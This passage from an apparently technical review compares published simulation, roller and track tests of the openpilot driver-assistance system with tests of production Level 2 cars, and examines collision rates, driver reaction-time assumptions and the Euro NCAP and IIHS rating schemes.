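Weng and colleagues do not name the openpilot release they tested, but the date of the work suggests the 0.8 series, which predates Experimental mode. They connected it to CARLA through comma.ai's bridge and added simulated radar, using the radar settings of Zhong and colleagues. Because openpilot combined the radar data with the camera's estimates, the results may not apply to cars that rely on the camera alone. Gaps went up to 30 m and speeds up to 15 m/s (54 km/h), and each run lasted five seconds.

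Because openpilot is not designed for emergency collision avoidance, the lead vehicle held a constant speed in the main search. For the simulated drivers tested for comparison, the lead vehicle braked at 5 m/s². All values below are averages over random seeds (five for openpilot, ten for the others). Overlap is the number of states that appear in every seed's set, divided by the number that appear in at least one.

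| System | ε | Runs | Collisions | Overlap between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC with AEB | 0.1 | 868 | 268 | 0.915 |
| ACC with AEB | 0.01 | 1,913 | 185 | 1.000 |
| Simulated driver, brakes at up to 7 m/s² | 0.1 | 194 | 41 | 0.965 |
| Simulated driver, brakes at up to 7 m/s² | 0.01 | 1,376 | 49 | 1.000 |
| openpilot | 0.1 | 704 | 142 | 0.897 |

The search deliberately starts runs next to known failures, so the 142 collisions in 704 runs do not amount to an accident rate of 20%. The overlap between the safe sets found with different seeds is more useful. About a tenth of the states classed as safe with at least one seed were missing from another seed's set. Weng and colleagues attribute this mainly to openpilot's randomness, but the ACC with AEB, which contains no randomness, reached an overlap of only 0.915 at the same ε. Much of the disagreement could therefore come from the loose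 stopping rule. A search of openpilot's main scenario at ε = 0.01 would help to separate the two causes, and at five seconds per run it should take only a few hours of simulated driving.

Within the set, openpilot was safe with high probability at any gap if it started no faster than the lead vehicle. The paper reverses this inequality, apparently by mistake. The set grew as the gap increased.

Behind a stationary vehicle, openpilot crashed from almost every starting state with a speed of 4.5 m/s (10 mph) or more. Its braking limit can't explain the crashes at the lower speeds, since stopping from 4.5 m/s within 10 m takes only 1 m/s² of deceleration. openpilot must have detected the vehicle late or ignored it. Its cruise speed was 25 mph in runs that started below that speed, so it could accelerate whenever it detected nothing ahead. The test is also harsher than a real approach because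 each run starts with openpilot already close to the vehicle.

The clearest evidence that chance affects the results comes from a simpler experiment, in which openpilot drove 48 cases from Euro NCAP's 2019 emergency-braking tests ten times each. Some cases ended in a collision in some runs but not in others. Ten runs is a small sample, so a case with no accidents may still carry some risk. If openpilot's true accident rate were 5% in every case, about 29 of the 48 would still show no accident in ten runs.

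The almost safe set's guarantee covers starts drawn at random from the boxes, and real traffic doesn't produce gaps and speeds in those proportions. An ε of 0.1 is also loose for driving that lasts longer than five seconds. If each five-second stretch had an independent 10% chance of leaving the set, only 28% of one-minute drives would stay inside.

The three numbers also leave out the ego vehicle's acceleration and what openpilot has seen in the previous seconds. A car that is speeding up towards the lead vehicle is in more danger than one that is braking, even if both have the same gap and the same speeds at that instant. Weng and colleagues argue that ignoring such history gives a worst case, because a system can only benefit from it, but that is doubtful for openpilot.

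## What published tests of openpilot found

Few researchers have published results for openpilot driving without injected errors. The fullest set is from Chen and colleagues, who in 2025 ran version 0.9.7 through scenarios S1 to S6, 20 times each.

| Scenario | Hazards (of 20) | Accidents (of 20) | Following distance | Hardest brake value | Minimum TTC | Warning threshold (TTC) | Distance to lane line |
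|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: steady slower lead vehicle | 1 | 0 | 26.0 m | 32.7% | 5.70 s | 4.42 s | 0.45 m |
| S2: lead vehicle speeds up | 1 | 0 | 29.2 m | 15.7% | 5.27 s | 4.38 s | 0.49 m |
| S3: lead vehicle slows down | 2 | 1 | 29.9 m | 46.7% | 3.71 s | 4.39 s | 0.07 m |
| S4: lead vehicle stops suddenly | 10 | 10 | 23.7 m | 86.7% | 0.85 s | 3.24 s | 0.63 m |
| S5: cut-in | 2 | 1 | 29.4 m | 58.0% | 2.33 s | 3.90 s | 0.44 m |
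| S6: nearer lead vehicle leaves | 3 | 0 | 28.2 m | 30.3% | 5.44 s | 4.46 s | 0.59 m |

openpilot had 12 accidents in 120 runs, 10 of them in S4. The other five scenarios produced 2 accidents in 100 runs. Chen and colleagues write that openpilot drove without accidents in most scenarios, including the cut-in, but their table has one accident in the cut-in and another in S3, where the lead vehicle only slows from 40 to 30 mph.

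Hazards also ended differently in S4. In the other scenarios, nine runs violated a safety margin and two ended in an accident, so openpilot usually recovered. In S4, all ten runs with a hazard ended in an accident, and the other ten had no hazard. This would be expected if the speed and gap when the lead vehicle braked already determined the outcome.

The minimum time-to-collision (TTC) fell below the warning threshold in the three scenarios with accidents (S3, S4 and S5) and stayed above it in the other three. Six scenarios are too few to show that the threshold is well tuned.

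### What the table leaves unclear

Chen and colleagues don't explain how they combined the 20 runs, which matters most for S3. That scenario had one accident and, as they describe it, no vehicle alongside. If openpilot hit the lead vehicle, time to collision (TTC) should have dropped to about zero in that run, and if it left the lane, the distance to the line should have dropped to zero or below. The table lists a TTC of 3.71 seconds and a distance of 0.07 m, so at least one of those columns probably doesn't show the worst value of the 20 runs.

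If the 0.07 m is the worst value, one car came within 7 cm of the line once. If it is the average of each run's minimum, the typical S3 run came that close, which would be a much more serious fault.

The warning threshold is odd in a similar way. It consists of 2.5 seconds of reaction time plus a part proportional to the car's speed. That part is 1.92 seconds in S1 and 0.74 seconds in S4, so the S4 threshold corresponds to 39% of the S1 speed. But the cars that crashed in S4 were approaching fast, so the S4 threshold must come from another part of the run, or from an average that includes time when the car was nearly stationary.

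The accident counts also combine straight and curved roads, so readers can't work out the accident rate for a sudden stop on a straight road, which would be the easiest figure to compare with other tests.

### Catching up with a slower vehicle

In the S1 run that Chen and colleagues plot, openpilot slowed from 21.7 to 9.6 m/s in 4.7 seconds behind a lead vehicle travelling at a steady 13.4 m/s. This left it 3.8 m/s slower than the lead vehicle.

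openpilot also braked late by its own standard. At those speeds, its following rule sets a target gap of about 96 m, and slowing from there to the 26 m at which it eventually followed takes only 0.5 m/s². The car averaged 2.6 m/s² instead. At that rate it closes only 13 m before the two speeds match, so if they matched at about 26 m, the hard braking began at about 40 m. The minimum TTC for S1 suggests a similar distance, because 5.7 seconds at a closing speed of 8.3 m/s is 47 m.

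Chen and colleagues describe openpilot as braking hard only at a very close distance. If these estimates are right, that description is too strong for S1, because braking at just 0.7 m/s² from 47 m is enough to avoid a collision. The driving was rough and could surprise a car behind, but it was not a near miss.

Consumer Reports saw something similar in a real car five years earlier. For *Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2020), the American consumer organisation fitted a test vehicle with a Comma Two, an older comma.ai device, and criticised openpilot for "harsh acceleration and braking" while trying to hold a constant speed. The date suggests it ran a version in the 0.7 series. comma.ai has rewritten much of the software since, so the cause may differ, but the observation makes it less likely that the simulator alone produced the swings in S1.

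Once openpilot had settled, its following distance was ordinary. The 24 to 30 m in the table is about 2 seconds of headway at 30 mph. In S2 the lead vehicle ends up at 40 mph, so the same distance is 1.6 seconds. For its *Evaluation of Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2020), AAA measured three production cars on a closed track behind a lead vehicle at 30 mph. The table below gives the average of nine runs for each car.

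| System | Gap at 30 mph | Time headway |
|---|---|---|
| openpilot 0.8.13 (target, not measured) | 22 m | 1.6 s |
| openpilot 0.9.7, S1 | 26 m | 1.9 s |
| 2020 Subaru Outback | 26 m | 1.9 s |
| 2019 BMW X7 | 28 m | 2.1 s |
| 2020 Kia Telluride | 35 m | 2.6 s |

The first row shows the distance openpilot aimed for in Beck and colleagues' 2024 tests. Chen and colleagues also found that openpilot 0.9.7 follows at a longer distance than an earlier version.

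The production cars varied more between runs than these averages show. In three runs of the same test, the BMW followed at 33, 28 and 22 m, so differences of a few metres between S1 and S6 do not indicate that openpilot has an unusual problem with following distance.

### Sudden stops

The S4 crashes happened particularly on curves that openpilot had entered too fast, and the late braking seen in S1 could explain them without any other fault. If openpilot is travelling at 21.7 m/s and begins to brake hard only 47 m behind the lead vehicle, just as the lead vehicle brakes at 6 m/s², the lead vehicle travels another 15 m before it stops. That gives openpilot 62 m in which to stop, but at its braking limit of 3.5 m/s² it needs 67 m, so it crashes. The same late braking only makes the ride rough when the lead vehicle holds a steady speed. As the avoidability calculation for S4 showed, whether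 such a crash counts as preventable depends on when the tester starts timing.

AAA's 2020 track tests also included a sudden stop, and none of the three cars hit anything. The test car followed a foam car that drove at 30 mph on a robotic platform. Five seconds after both reached a steady speed, the foam car braked to a stop at 0.30, 0.45 or 0.60 g (2.9 to 5.9 m/s²). AAA ran each braking rate three times per car, for a total of 27 runs.

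At the hardest rate, the cars stopped in different ways:

| Car | Average gap before braking | Average peak deceleration | Average gap after stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW X7 | 28 m | 1.26 g | 1.0 m |
| Subaru Outback | 26 m | 1.02 g | 0.7 m |
| Kia Telluride | 37 m | 0.52 g | 2.4 m |

The Kia followed from farther back, so it could brake half as hard and still stop with more distance left. The BMW first braked at about 0.35 g, almost exactly openpilot's limit, and then at about 1.2 g. This looks like cruise control reaching its limit, followed by automatic emergency braking (AEB). A simulated openpilot without AEB has only the cruise control braking.

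The crash counts, 10 in 20 runs for openpilot and 0 in 27 for AAA's cars, do not show that openpilot is far worse, because AAA's cars had already settled behind the lead vehicle, whereas in S4 openpilot was still catching up from 50 mph. From its usual gap of 26 m at 30 mph, openpilot could also avoid the crash in AAA's hardest version if it began full braking within about 1.2 seconds. A fair comparison would require repeating S4 with the stop triggered only after openpilot has followed at a steady gap for five seconds.

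An older study might seem to offer a baseline for sudden stops. Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, ran openpilot 0.4.2 from 60 mph behind a lead vehicle that did one of five things:

- held 40 mph
- held 25 mph
- sped up and then slowed down
- slowed down and then sped up
- slowed to a full stop

The study used the fault-free runs only as a reference for detecting when an injected error had changed the brake, gas or steering commands. It gives no hazard or accident results for those runs, so it doesn't show how often openpilot 0.4.2 crashed without injected errors.

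The reference runs suggest that the old simulator gave nearly the same results each time a scenario was repeated. In 365 of 5,640 runs with randomly timed errors, the commands did not deviate from the reference, which would be unlikely if ordinary runs differed from one another. In 2018, openpilot relied mainly on radar for the lead vehicle, and the simulator supplied the radar data. The runs without injected errors therefore tested how openpilot braked for a vehicle whose position the simulator had supplied.

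### Stationary vehicles

The main evidence on stationary cars comes from Beck and colleagues, who ran a RAV4 on rollers with a modified openpilot 0.8.13. They placed a stopped vehicle 125 m ahead, let the RAV4 accelerate from rest to 30 mph, and waited for it to stop or hit the vehicle. They did this five times for each of nine combinations of lighting, weather and lead vehicle, 45 runs in all.

Many of these runs ended in a collision or close to one. A car that used half of the 125 m to reach 30 mph could still stop in the remaining distance by braking at only 1.4 m/s², so braking strength was not the obstacle. Beck and colleagues plot the results but do not count the collisions, so an accident rate cannot be calculated from their study. They also had one person drive the test by hand, watching the simulated road on a screen. openpilot let TTC fall considerably lower than that driver did.

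The collision risk came mostly from the network's distance estimates. Beck and colleagues averaged the ratio of estimated to true gap over each run and compared it with the run's minimum time to collision (TTC). The correlation was −0.89, so runs in which openpilot overestimated the distance more tended to come closer to a collision. Openpilot overestimated the distance to a black saloon more consistently than the distance to an ambulance with reflective markings.

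Unexpectedly, runs with the sun low behind the stopped vehicle were the safest for both vehicles. Openpilot braked least for the black saloon at night and hit it. It stopped more safely for the saloon in rain and light fog than on a clear evening. Beck and colleagues could not explain why glare helped.

Their replays of a recorded path covered many more conditions. Fog made little difference up to about 40% of the simulator's maximum, but beyond that the overestimate grew steadily, and they expect collisions above roughly 60%. The sun's position also mattered. The worst angle was from behind and to the right, where roadside pillars cast shadows across the road.

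All of this depends on simulated images without radar, but Weng and colleagues, who did simulate radar, saw similar crashes into stationary vehicles.

Production cars had the same trouble in AAA's 2020 track tests. Testers parked a foam car half over the right-hand lane line, as if it had broken down, and approached it at 30 mph with driver assistance on. Three cars made three runs each and hit the foam car in 6 of the 9 runs, which AAA reports as 66%.

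| Car | Run | Gap when braking began | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW X7 | 1 | No braking | Hit at 28.9 mph |
| | 2 | 10.0 m | Hit at 25.1 mph |
| | 3 | 29.5 m | Stopped |
| Kia Telluride | 1 | 8.5 m | Hit at 23.1 mph |
| | 2 | 4.8 m | Hit at 27.3 mph |
| | 3 | 1.9 m | Hit at 28.6 mph |
| Subaru Outback | 1 | 26.1 m | Stopped |
| | 2 | 27.7 m | Stopped |
| | 3 | 13.7 m | Hit at 14.4 mph |

Every run in which the car began to brake 26 m or more from the target ended without contact, and every run in which it began at 14 m or less ended in a crash. A car braking at openpilot's limit needs 25.7 m to stop from 30 mph, so openpilot could also have avoided a crash in the three runs where these cars did, if it had detected the target equally early. The BMW did not respond to the foam car in its first run and stopped comfortably for it in its third. The cars gave a warning in eight of the nine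 runs, but often too late for a driver to use. In the Kia's third run, the warning came 0.6 seconds before impact.

Beale, Kefauver and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Level 2 ADAS Performance in Specific Crash-Imminent Scenarios*, tested four newer production cars with Level 2 systems on a closed track, in situations selected from crash data. Whether automatic emergency braking (AEB) engaged depended strongly on the time to collision when the car identified the vehicle it was about to hit. Each car also handed over from driver assistance to emergency systems differently when approaching a vehicle from behind. A result for openpilot with one car's AEB may therefore not apply to another car.

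### Cut-ins

One of the 20 runs of the cut-in scenario, S5, ended in an accident, and the minimum TTC was 2.33 seconds. If the ego vehicle was still closing at the full 20 mph then, it was 21 m behind and needed to brake at 1.9 m/s² to avoid a collision, a little over half of what openpilot may use. S5 therefore seems to have been a moderate cut-in, much gentler than Euro NCAP's motorway version. openpilot did fairly well, but the 20 runs are little evidence of how it handles the close cut-ins that worry comma.ai.

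Road tests suggest that cut-ins are a weakness of commercial systems. In October 2024, drivers for AAA took five new cars with Level 2 systems through heavy traffic on Los Angeles motorways, about 342 miles each. They pressed a button whenever the system behaved abnormally or inadequately. AAA's *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) gives the totals:

| Event | Count | Driver intervened |
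|---|---|---|
| Inadequate response to a cut-in | 199 | 179 |
| Inadequate lane centering | 151 | 110 |
| Did not move off again after a stop | 71 | 71 |
| Lane centering or ACC switched off | 57 | 55 |
| Inadequate deceleration | 43 | 30 |
| Other | 12 | 6 |

An event occurred every 3.2 miles on average, and a poorly handled cut-in every 8.6 miles. The two cars whose systems allow hands-off driving had an event every 7.2 miles, while the three that require hands on the wheel had one every 2.3 miles.

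These figures are hard to compare with S5, which measures the failure rate per cut-in. AAA's drivers intervened before anyone could see whether the car would have crashed, so the 179 interventions can't be counted as crashes. AAA also doesn't report how many cut-ins the cars handled well, so that rate can't be calculated.

In AAA's trial drives, longer following settings attracted so many cut-ins that the testers set four of the cars to their closest distance and the fifth to its second-closest, the shortest it would allow. openpilot's standard setting leaves 38 m at 50 mph, so on a busy road it may encounter more cut-ins than a car on its closest setting, but each would start with a larger gap.

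### Lane position

In five of the six scenarios, openpilot's smallest distance to the lane line was between 0.44 and 0.63 m. A centred car has about 0.95 m on each side, so openpilot strayed from the centre by at most 0.3 to 0.5 m in each of these scenarios. Chen and colleagues found that it strayed most in fast turns, which they attribute to poor coordination between steering and speed control.

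S3's margin of 0.07 m doesn't fit the pattern. The lead vehicle starts at 40 mph in S3, so openpilot may have taken a curve faster than it would behind a 30 mph vehicle, and sideways acceleration in the same curve is 78% higher at 40 mph than at 30 mph. But the lead vehicle also reaches 40 mph in S2, where the margin was 0.49 m. S3's margin might be smaller because openpilot braked in the curve as the lead vehicle slowed. S4 had the largest margin, 0.63 m, probably because a car that stops or crashes covers less road on which to drift.

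The results for openpilot were better in the roller tests. Beck and colleagues found that it generally stayed at least as close to the middle of the lane as the human driver, and varied less between runs. They tested at 30 to 35 mph behind a lead vehicle moving at a constant speed, which is easier than S3.

In AAA's 2020 lane test, on fresh markings at 45 mph, the BMW's right side stayed between 0.11 and 0.41 m from the line, averaged over five runs. The Kia kept 0.6 to 0.9 m away and the Subaru 0.8 to 1.2 m. A production car can evidently drive close to the line for a long time without leaving its lane, so a minimum of 0.07 m in a single openpilot run would not be remarkable. However, the BMW's position was nearly the same in every run, and one minimum doesn't show whether openpilot's was too.

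Li and colleagues give the most favourable account, based on real traffic scenes they rebuilt in MetaDrive in 2023. openpilot kept its lane on city streets and stopped smoothly at crowded junctions. They tested it only where the road did not divide, and they describe the drives without counting successes and failures. openpilot stopped at traffic lights, which suggests that they used Experimental mode, and therefore version 0.9 or later.

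### Rankings

Consumer Reports' 2020 ranking is the best-known result in openpilot's favour. It scored 18 systems, and openpilot came first with 78 points, ahead of Cadillac's Super Cruise (69) and Tesla's Autopilot (57). Mazda's system came last with 27.

The score combined 36 tests, each rated from 1 to 10 on measurements and expert judgement. They fell into five groups:

- capability and performance
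- keeping the driver engaged
- ease of use
- making clear when the system is safe to use
- response to an unresponsive driver

Only the first group is about driving. In that group, openpilot did well on lane keeping, but much of the praise was for other things, such as its driver-facing camera, which Consumer Reports rated one of the two best driver monitors, and its clear distinction between on and off.

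The testers were less impressed with openpilot's speed control. They disliked its harsh acceleration and braking and its fixed following distance, which comma.ai has since made adjustable. Mercedes-Benz's system responded best when other cars cut in or out, but it scored 46 overall. A system can evidently win this ranking by a wide margin without being the best at the situations in S5 and S6, so openpilot's 78 points are poor evidence of how well it avoids collisions.

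The ranking is also old. By October 2023, Ford's BlueCruise ranked first among 17 vehicles, according to Autoblog's *Ford BlueCruise tops Consumer Reports tests of advanced driver assist systems* (2023). Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) gives four cars the top grade, "Very Good", for their balance of driver engagement and safety backup. Like the Consumer Reports score, this grade covers more than how well the car drives.

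A Chinese test from July 2025 was much closer to a scenario test. ByteDance's car site Dongchedi and the state broadcaster CCTV put Level 2 cars into staged emergencies. Electrek describes 36 cars in six motorway scenarios, followed by 26 cars in nine urban ones, which makes 450 runs. iChongqing reports an average pass rate of 35.74%, and 15 models failed every motorway scenario. Profit's *Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025) reports that Tesla's Model 3 and Model X did best on the motorway, passing five of the six scenarios.

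Each car had only one attempt at each scenario. AAA's BMW would have failed such a test on its first run and passed on its third, so the ranking of individual models may depend a lot on luck. The average over 450 runs is less affected by luck. It helps put openpilot's accidents in S4 in context, since commercial systems also fail often when testers choose hard scenarios.

### comma.ai's list against the results

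The published tests supply some of the numbers missing from comma.ai's *Limitations* page.

| comma.ai's warning | Test results |
|---|---|
| A vehicle ahead stops quickly | Accidents in 10 of 20 runs of S4 (0.9.7) |
| A vehicle in the lane is not moving | Collisions and near-collisions on the rollers (0.8.13) |
| Close cut-ins | 1 accident in 20 moderate cut-ins (0.9.7) |
| Braking when not required | Needlessly hard braking and speed swings in S1 (0.9.7) |
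| Limited steering in sharp curves | 0.07 m from the lane line in S3 (0.9.7) |
| A cut-out reveals a stationary or slow vehicle | No accidents in 20 runs of S6, where the revealed vehicle does 30 mph (0.9.7) |
| A vehicle is only partly in the lane | No openpilot result in these tests; three production cars hit one in 6 of 9 runs |

The results for curves only partly match comma.ai's list. comma.ai warns of unexpected acceleration after openpilot misses a vehicle in a curve, but the problem in S4 was the speed at which the car entered the curve. A tester who watched only for acceleration would overlook this problem.

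comma.ai lists direct sunlight among the conditions that can make openpilot's cruise control fail, but mentions night driving only as a problem for the driver-monitoring camera. In Beck and colleagues' roller tests, however, openpilot made its safest stops in glare and had collisions at night. The tests used only five runs per condition, an old driving model and artificial images, so they are weak evidence that glare is harmless. The night collisions are still a good reason to run the stationary-vehicle test in the dark, with a dark car as the target.

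## Including the driver in the test

A Level 2 system should be safe together with the driver who supervises it, so a crash in a simulation without a driver does not show whether the car would have crashed on the road. Testers can include the driver by scripting one in the simulation, by surprising real people on a track or in a driving simulator, or by scoring how well the system checks that the driver is paying attention. Testers can use a scripted driver in thousands of runs, but it does only what they programmed. Tests with real people show how drivers react, although each person can be surprised only once.

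### A scripted driver

The driver in the simulations by Chen and colleagues is a short list of rules. The driver makes an emergency stop, without steering, if any of these things happens:

- the forward collision warning sounds
- the car accelerates unexpectedly
- the car exceeds the speed limit by more than 10%
- the gap to the lead vehicle becomes unsafe, for example shorter than one vehicle length
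- another vehicle starts to cut in

The driver steers back to the middle of the lane after a lane departure warning or when the predicted distance to the lane line is less than 0.5 m. Every reaction begins 2.5 seconds after its trigger, an average that the researchers took from government guidelines and earlier studies.

Some of these triggers come too late. If the car is 4.6 m behind the lead vehicle and closing at more than 1.8 m/s, they collide before the 2.5 seconds are over. Others are too sensitive. The driver makes an emergency stop for every cut-in, including gentle ones, so a tester can't tell from these runs whether openpilot would have coped by itself. In four of the six fault-free scenarios, openpilot came within 0.5 m of the lane line, which would probably have triggered the steering rule during ordinary driving. A tester should first run a scripted driver without injected errors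 and count how often it intervenes.

### How the delay changes the outcome

Chen and colleagues injected errors into openpilot's perception and varied the delay from 1.0 to 3.5 seconds. The errors affected the distance to the lead vehicle, the steering, or both. Without any intervention, every run ended in an accident. The table gives the share of accidents that the driver prevented with no other safety system switched on. Each figure for a single error type is probably based on 120 runs, and the last column is the average of the three types.

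| Delay | Distance errors | Steering errors | Both | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 53% | 78% | 71% | 67% |
| 1.5 s | 55% | 56% | 70% | 60% |
| 2.0 s | 55% | 58% | 68% | 60% |
| 2.5 s | 40% | 48% | 69% | 53% |
| 3.0 s | 43% | 53% | 61% | 52% |
| 3.5 s | 42% | 40% | 53% | 45% |

A driver who takes 3.5 seconds to react prevents about a third fewer accidents than one who takes 1 second. But with distance errors or steering errors alone, the driver did slightly better at 3.0 seconds than at 2.5. Chance can explain these rises, because the largest is 4 percentage points and the difference between two rates from 120 runs has a standard error of about 6 points.

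The runs also covered only 12 starting states (six scenarios with two starting gaps each), with ten runs from each. If a slightly longer delay turns one starting state from always saved to never saved, the rate drops by 8 points. The fall from 55% to 40% between 2.0 and 2.5 seconds could come from about two starting states. The results support the claim that quicker drivers prevent more accidents, but not a specific delay below which a driver is quick enough.

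Chen and colleagues conclude that intervention succeeds more often when the driver reacts in under 2 seconds. The steering results support this most clearly, but only for a reaction time of 1.0 second. With distance errors, a driver who reacted in 1 second did no better than one who took 2. The warning may have sounded too late for the faster reaction to help, which would happen if it relied on the same wrong distance as openpilot.

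### When emergency braking overrides the driver

With distance errors, AEB that had its own data source prevented every accident, while the driver alone prevented 40% at the standard delay. When Chen and colleagues combined both types of error, the driver alone did better than the driver and AEB together:

| What was switched on, both types of error | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| Driver | 69% |
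| Driver and safety check | 38% |
| Driver, safety check and AEB with corrupted data | 50% |
| Driver, safety check and AEB with its own data | 52% |

The researchers gave AEB priority over the driver. Most of the accidents in this group were lane departures, which a driver can prevent by steering, whereas AEB can only brake. They conclude that AEB overrode the driver's steering, which was the better response. The interventions recorded for the AEB with its own data fit this conclusion, since the driver steered in 12.5% of those runs, compared with 32.5% without AEB.

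The comparison changes two things at once, though, because every run that combined the driver with AEB also included the safety check, the software copy of the panda's limits. The driver and the safety check without AEB prevented only 38% of accidents, so adding AEB to that pair helped. Chen and colleagues do not explain why adding the check lowered prevention by 31 points here but changed it by 5 points or less with either type of error alone. Runs with the driver and AEB but no safety check would show how much of the loss AEB caused.

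A driver's steering can still conflict with an emergency stop, so anyone who simulates both has to decide which takes priority. The safest choice is to find out what the actual car does in that situation and copy it.

### The objection to a fixed delay

In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman argues that people get worse at supervising automation as it improves. After a car has stopped correctly at 999 stop signs, its driver is unlikely to be ready to brake at the thousandth. A driver who has mentally tuned out can take tens of seconds to understand the situation again, and at 50 mph a car travels 224 m in ten seconds.

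If this is right, assuming a 2.5-second reaction time overstates how well drivers supervise the system, especially when the system is good. Drivers of a new version of openpilot that fails a tenth as often as the old one will probably react more slowly when it does fail. A test that assumes the same reaction time for both versions will therefore overstate the improvement. A fixed delay also assumes that everybody reacts eventually. If one driver in five did not react at all, the 69% in the table above would fall to 55%.

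Koopman gives no measured reaction times for openpilot or any other Level 2 system, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed rules may not reflect how people behave in emergencies.

A tester can partly avoid the dispute by reporting how much time the driver had to react, which readers can compare with the reaction time they think is realistic. In the S4 example from the discussion of pass limits, the lead vehicle brakes from 30 mph at 6 m/s² with the ego vehicle 24 m behind. If the ego vehicle is also doing 30 mph, a driver who brakes at 7 m/s² has just under 2 seconds to react. If it is still doing 50 mph, the driver has 0.15 seconds, so only a driver who had already noticed that openpilot was not slowing down could have prevented the crash.

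### Real drivers on a track

Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute tested how people supervise a real system. In *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments*, Wiggerich describes how 39 drivers with no experience of driver assistance followed a lead vehicle around a 1.6 km test track in a Tesla Model 3. Twenty used Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, at its closest following setting, and 19 drove the same car by hand. The drivers believed they were judging the car's comfort.

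After 14 laps, or about half an hour, a helper pulled a dummy car out of a tent and placed it in the lane. The lead vehicle approached the dummy at 60 km/h and swerved into the next lane about 15 m before reaching it. Because of the bend in the track, the participants could see the dummy for at least 10 seconds before they reached it. Neither Autopilot nor the car's AEB could avoid the collision, so the participants had to brake or steer.

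| | Autopilot (20 drivers) | Manual (19 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the minimum TTCs | 1.26 s | 3.79 s |
| Drivers with a minimum TTC below 1 s | 50% | 0% |
| Collisions | 3 | 0 |
| Reactions rated critical or dangerous | 20% | 0% |

The difference in minimum TTC is far too large to be due to chance. The difference in collisions is weaker evidence, because chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 23% of the time, according to an exact test.

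Wiggerich had set three conditions for a pass: no participant hits the dummy, the mean minimum TTC exceeds 1 second, and the experimenter in the passenger seat rates no reaction as critical. The first condition comes from a European code of practice, under which 20 successes by 20 drivers show that at least 85% of drivers can control the situation. By the same arithmetic, 20 runs without an accident rule out an accident rate above 14%. Autopilot failed the first and third conditions but passed the second, because one driver had a minimum TTC of 6.3 seconds. Without that driver the mean falls to about 1.0 second, which is on the limit, and Wiggerich suggests using the median or a quartile instead.

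All the participants had their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road when the lead vehicle swerved. Manual drivers often slowed down as soon as they saw the dummy, 5 to 10 seconds before they would have reached it, and some changed lanes before the lead vehicle did. Most of the Autopilot drivers waited for the car to handle the situation or warn them. Wiggerich suggests they waited because increasing the distance to the lead vehicle would have meant pressing a button several times or braking, which switches the system off.

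These results also show that a scripted driver's fixed delay can be too pessimistic when people see a hazard coming. If a participant followed one second behind a lead vehicle 5 m long, the dummy was about 37 m ahead when the swerve began. A driver who started to brake 2.5 seconds later would have travelled 42 m by then and hit the dummy at full speed, yet 17 of the 20 Autopilot drivers avoided it.

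A tester should correct the study's limitations before copying it. Manual drivers chose their own following distance, so part of their advantage may have come from starting farther back. The experimenter who rated the reactions knew who was using Autopilot. The participants were also new to the system. People who have used such a system for months might react faster because they know its faults, or more slowly because they trust it.

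The same test would be somewhat easier with openpilot, since its closest following setting should leave a gap of about 27 m at 60 km/h. The dummy would then be 47 m ahead at the start of the swerve, and openpilot could stop by braking at 3.0 m/s² if it detected the dummy at once. To test the driver, the tester would have to make openpilot fail, for example by having the lead vehicle swerve later. A driving simulator allows more dangerous versions, but participants know that a crash can't hurt them.

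### Grades for the car and driver together

Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving* (July 2026 version) grades Level 2 systems on the balance between what the car can do and how well it keeps the driver involved. The car gets up to 100 points for vehicle assistance, which includes the cruise control and steering tests described earlier, and up to 100 for driver engagement. Only the lower score counts, and it is added to a score of up to 100 for safety backup, which includes AEB and the response to a driver who has fallen asleep.

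| Grade | Points needed, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Very Good | 160 |
| Good | 140 |
| Moderate | 120 |
| Entry | 100 |

A hypothetical car with 90 points for assistance, 55 for engagement and 70 for backup would score 55 + 70 = 125, which is Moderate. Perfect steering and braking would add no points, while raising engagement to 90 would lift the car to Very Good.

A quarter of the engagement points are for driver monitoring. The car earns most of these by detecting long glances away from the road, repeated short glances and phone use, and by responding with a warning or an intervention. It can earn extra points by locking the driver out of the assistance for the rest of the journey after three distractions within 30 minutes. Another quarter covers the information given to buyers, including the system's name. Euro NCAP gives 10 points for a name that includes "assist" and none for a name that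 suggests automation, such as one with "pilot" in it, so openpilot would score zero for its name.

The grade is separate from the car's star rating, but a car with a Level 2 system now needs at least half the points for driver monitoring and for steering cooperation to earn any driver-monitoring points in the star rating.

Wiggerich criticised the 2020 version of the scheme because it measured the car's performance but judged driver engagement from design features, such as icons and colours. The 2026 protocol includes spot checks of the distraction warnings but still does not measure whether drivers react in time to a hazard.

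The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, does not assess driving performance in *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024). A small team could copy the tests it describes. Testers cover the driver-facing camera with foil, drape cheesecloth over a driver's face, have the driver look down or hold a foam block the size of a phone, and hang a weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand. They run most tests three times and count the worst result.

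To get the best mark for attention reminders, the car must alert the driver through two senses within 10 seconds of inattention, and add a third kind of alert or start slowing down within 20 seconds. Failures add demerits, and a car with more than 49 is rated poor overall. A poor mark for driver monitoring adds 30 demerits. A poor mark on the safety-feature tests, which check for example that AEB stays on, adds 50. A car that disables AEB when openpilot engages would arguably fail two of the six safety-feature tests, which would add 30 demerits and limit its overall rating to marginal at best.

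Of the first 14 systems from carmakers that IIHS rated, one was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor, according to its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024). The acceptable one was Lexus's Teammate. PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024) lists Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise among the poor ones. Ford's system had come first in Consumer Reports' ranking five months earlier, so results depend heavily on what is scored.

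IIHS's safeguard ratings do not affect its best-known awards. The award criteria in its *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (September 2026) cover crash tests, headlights and crash prevention, so a car can win the top award with poor safeguards.

### UN Regulation 171 and China

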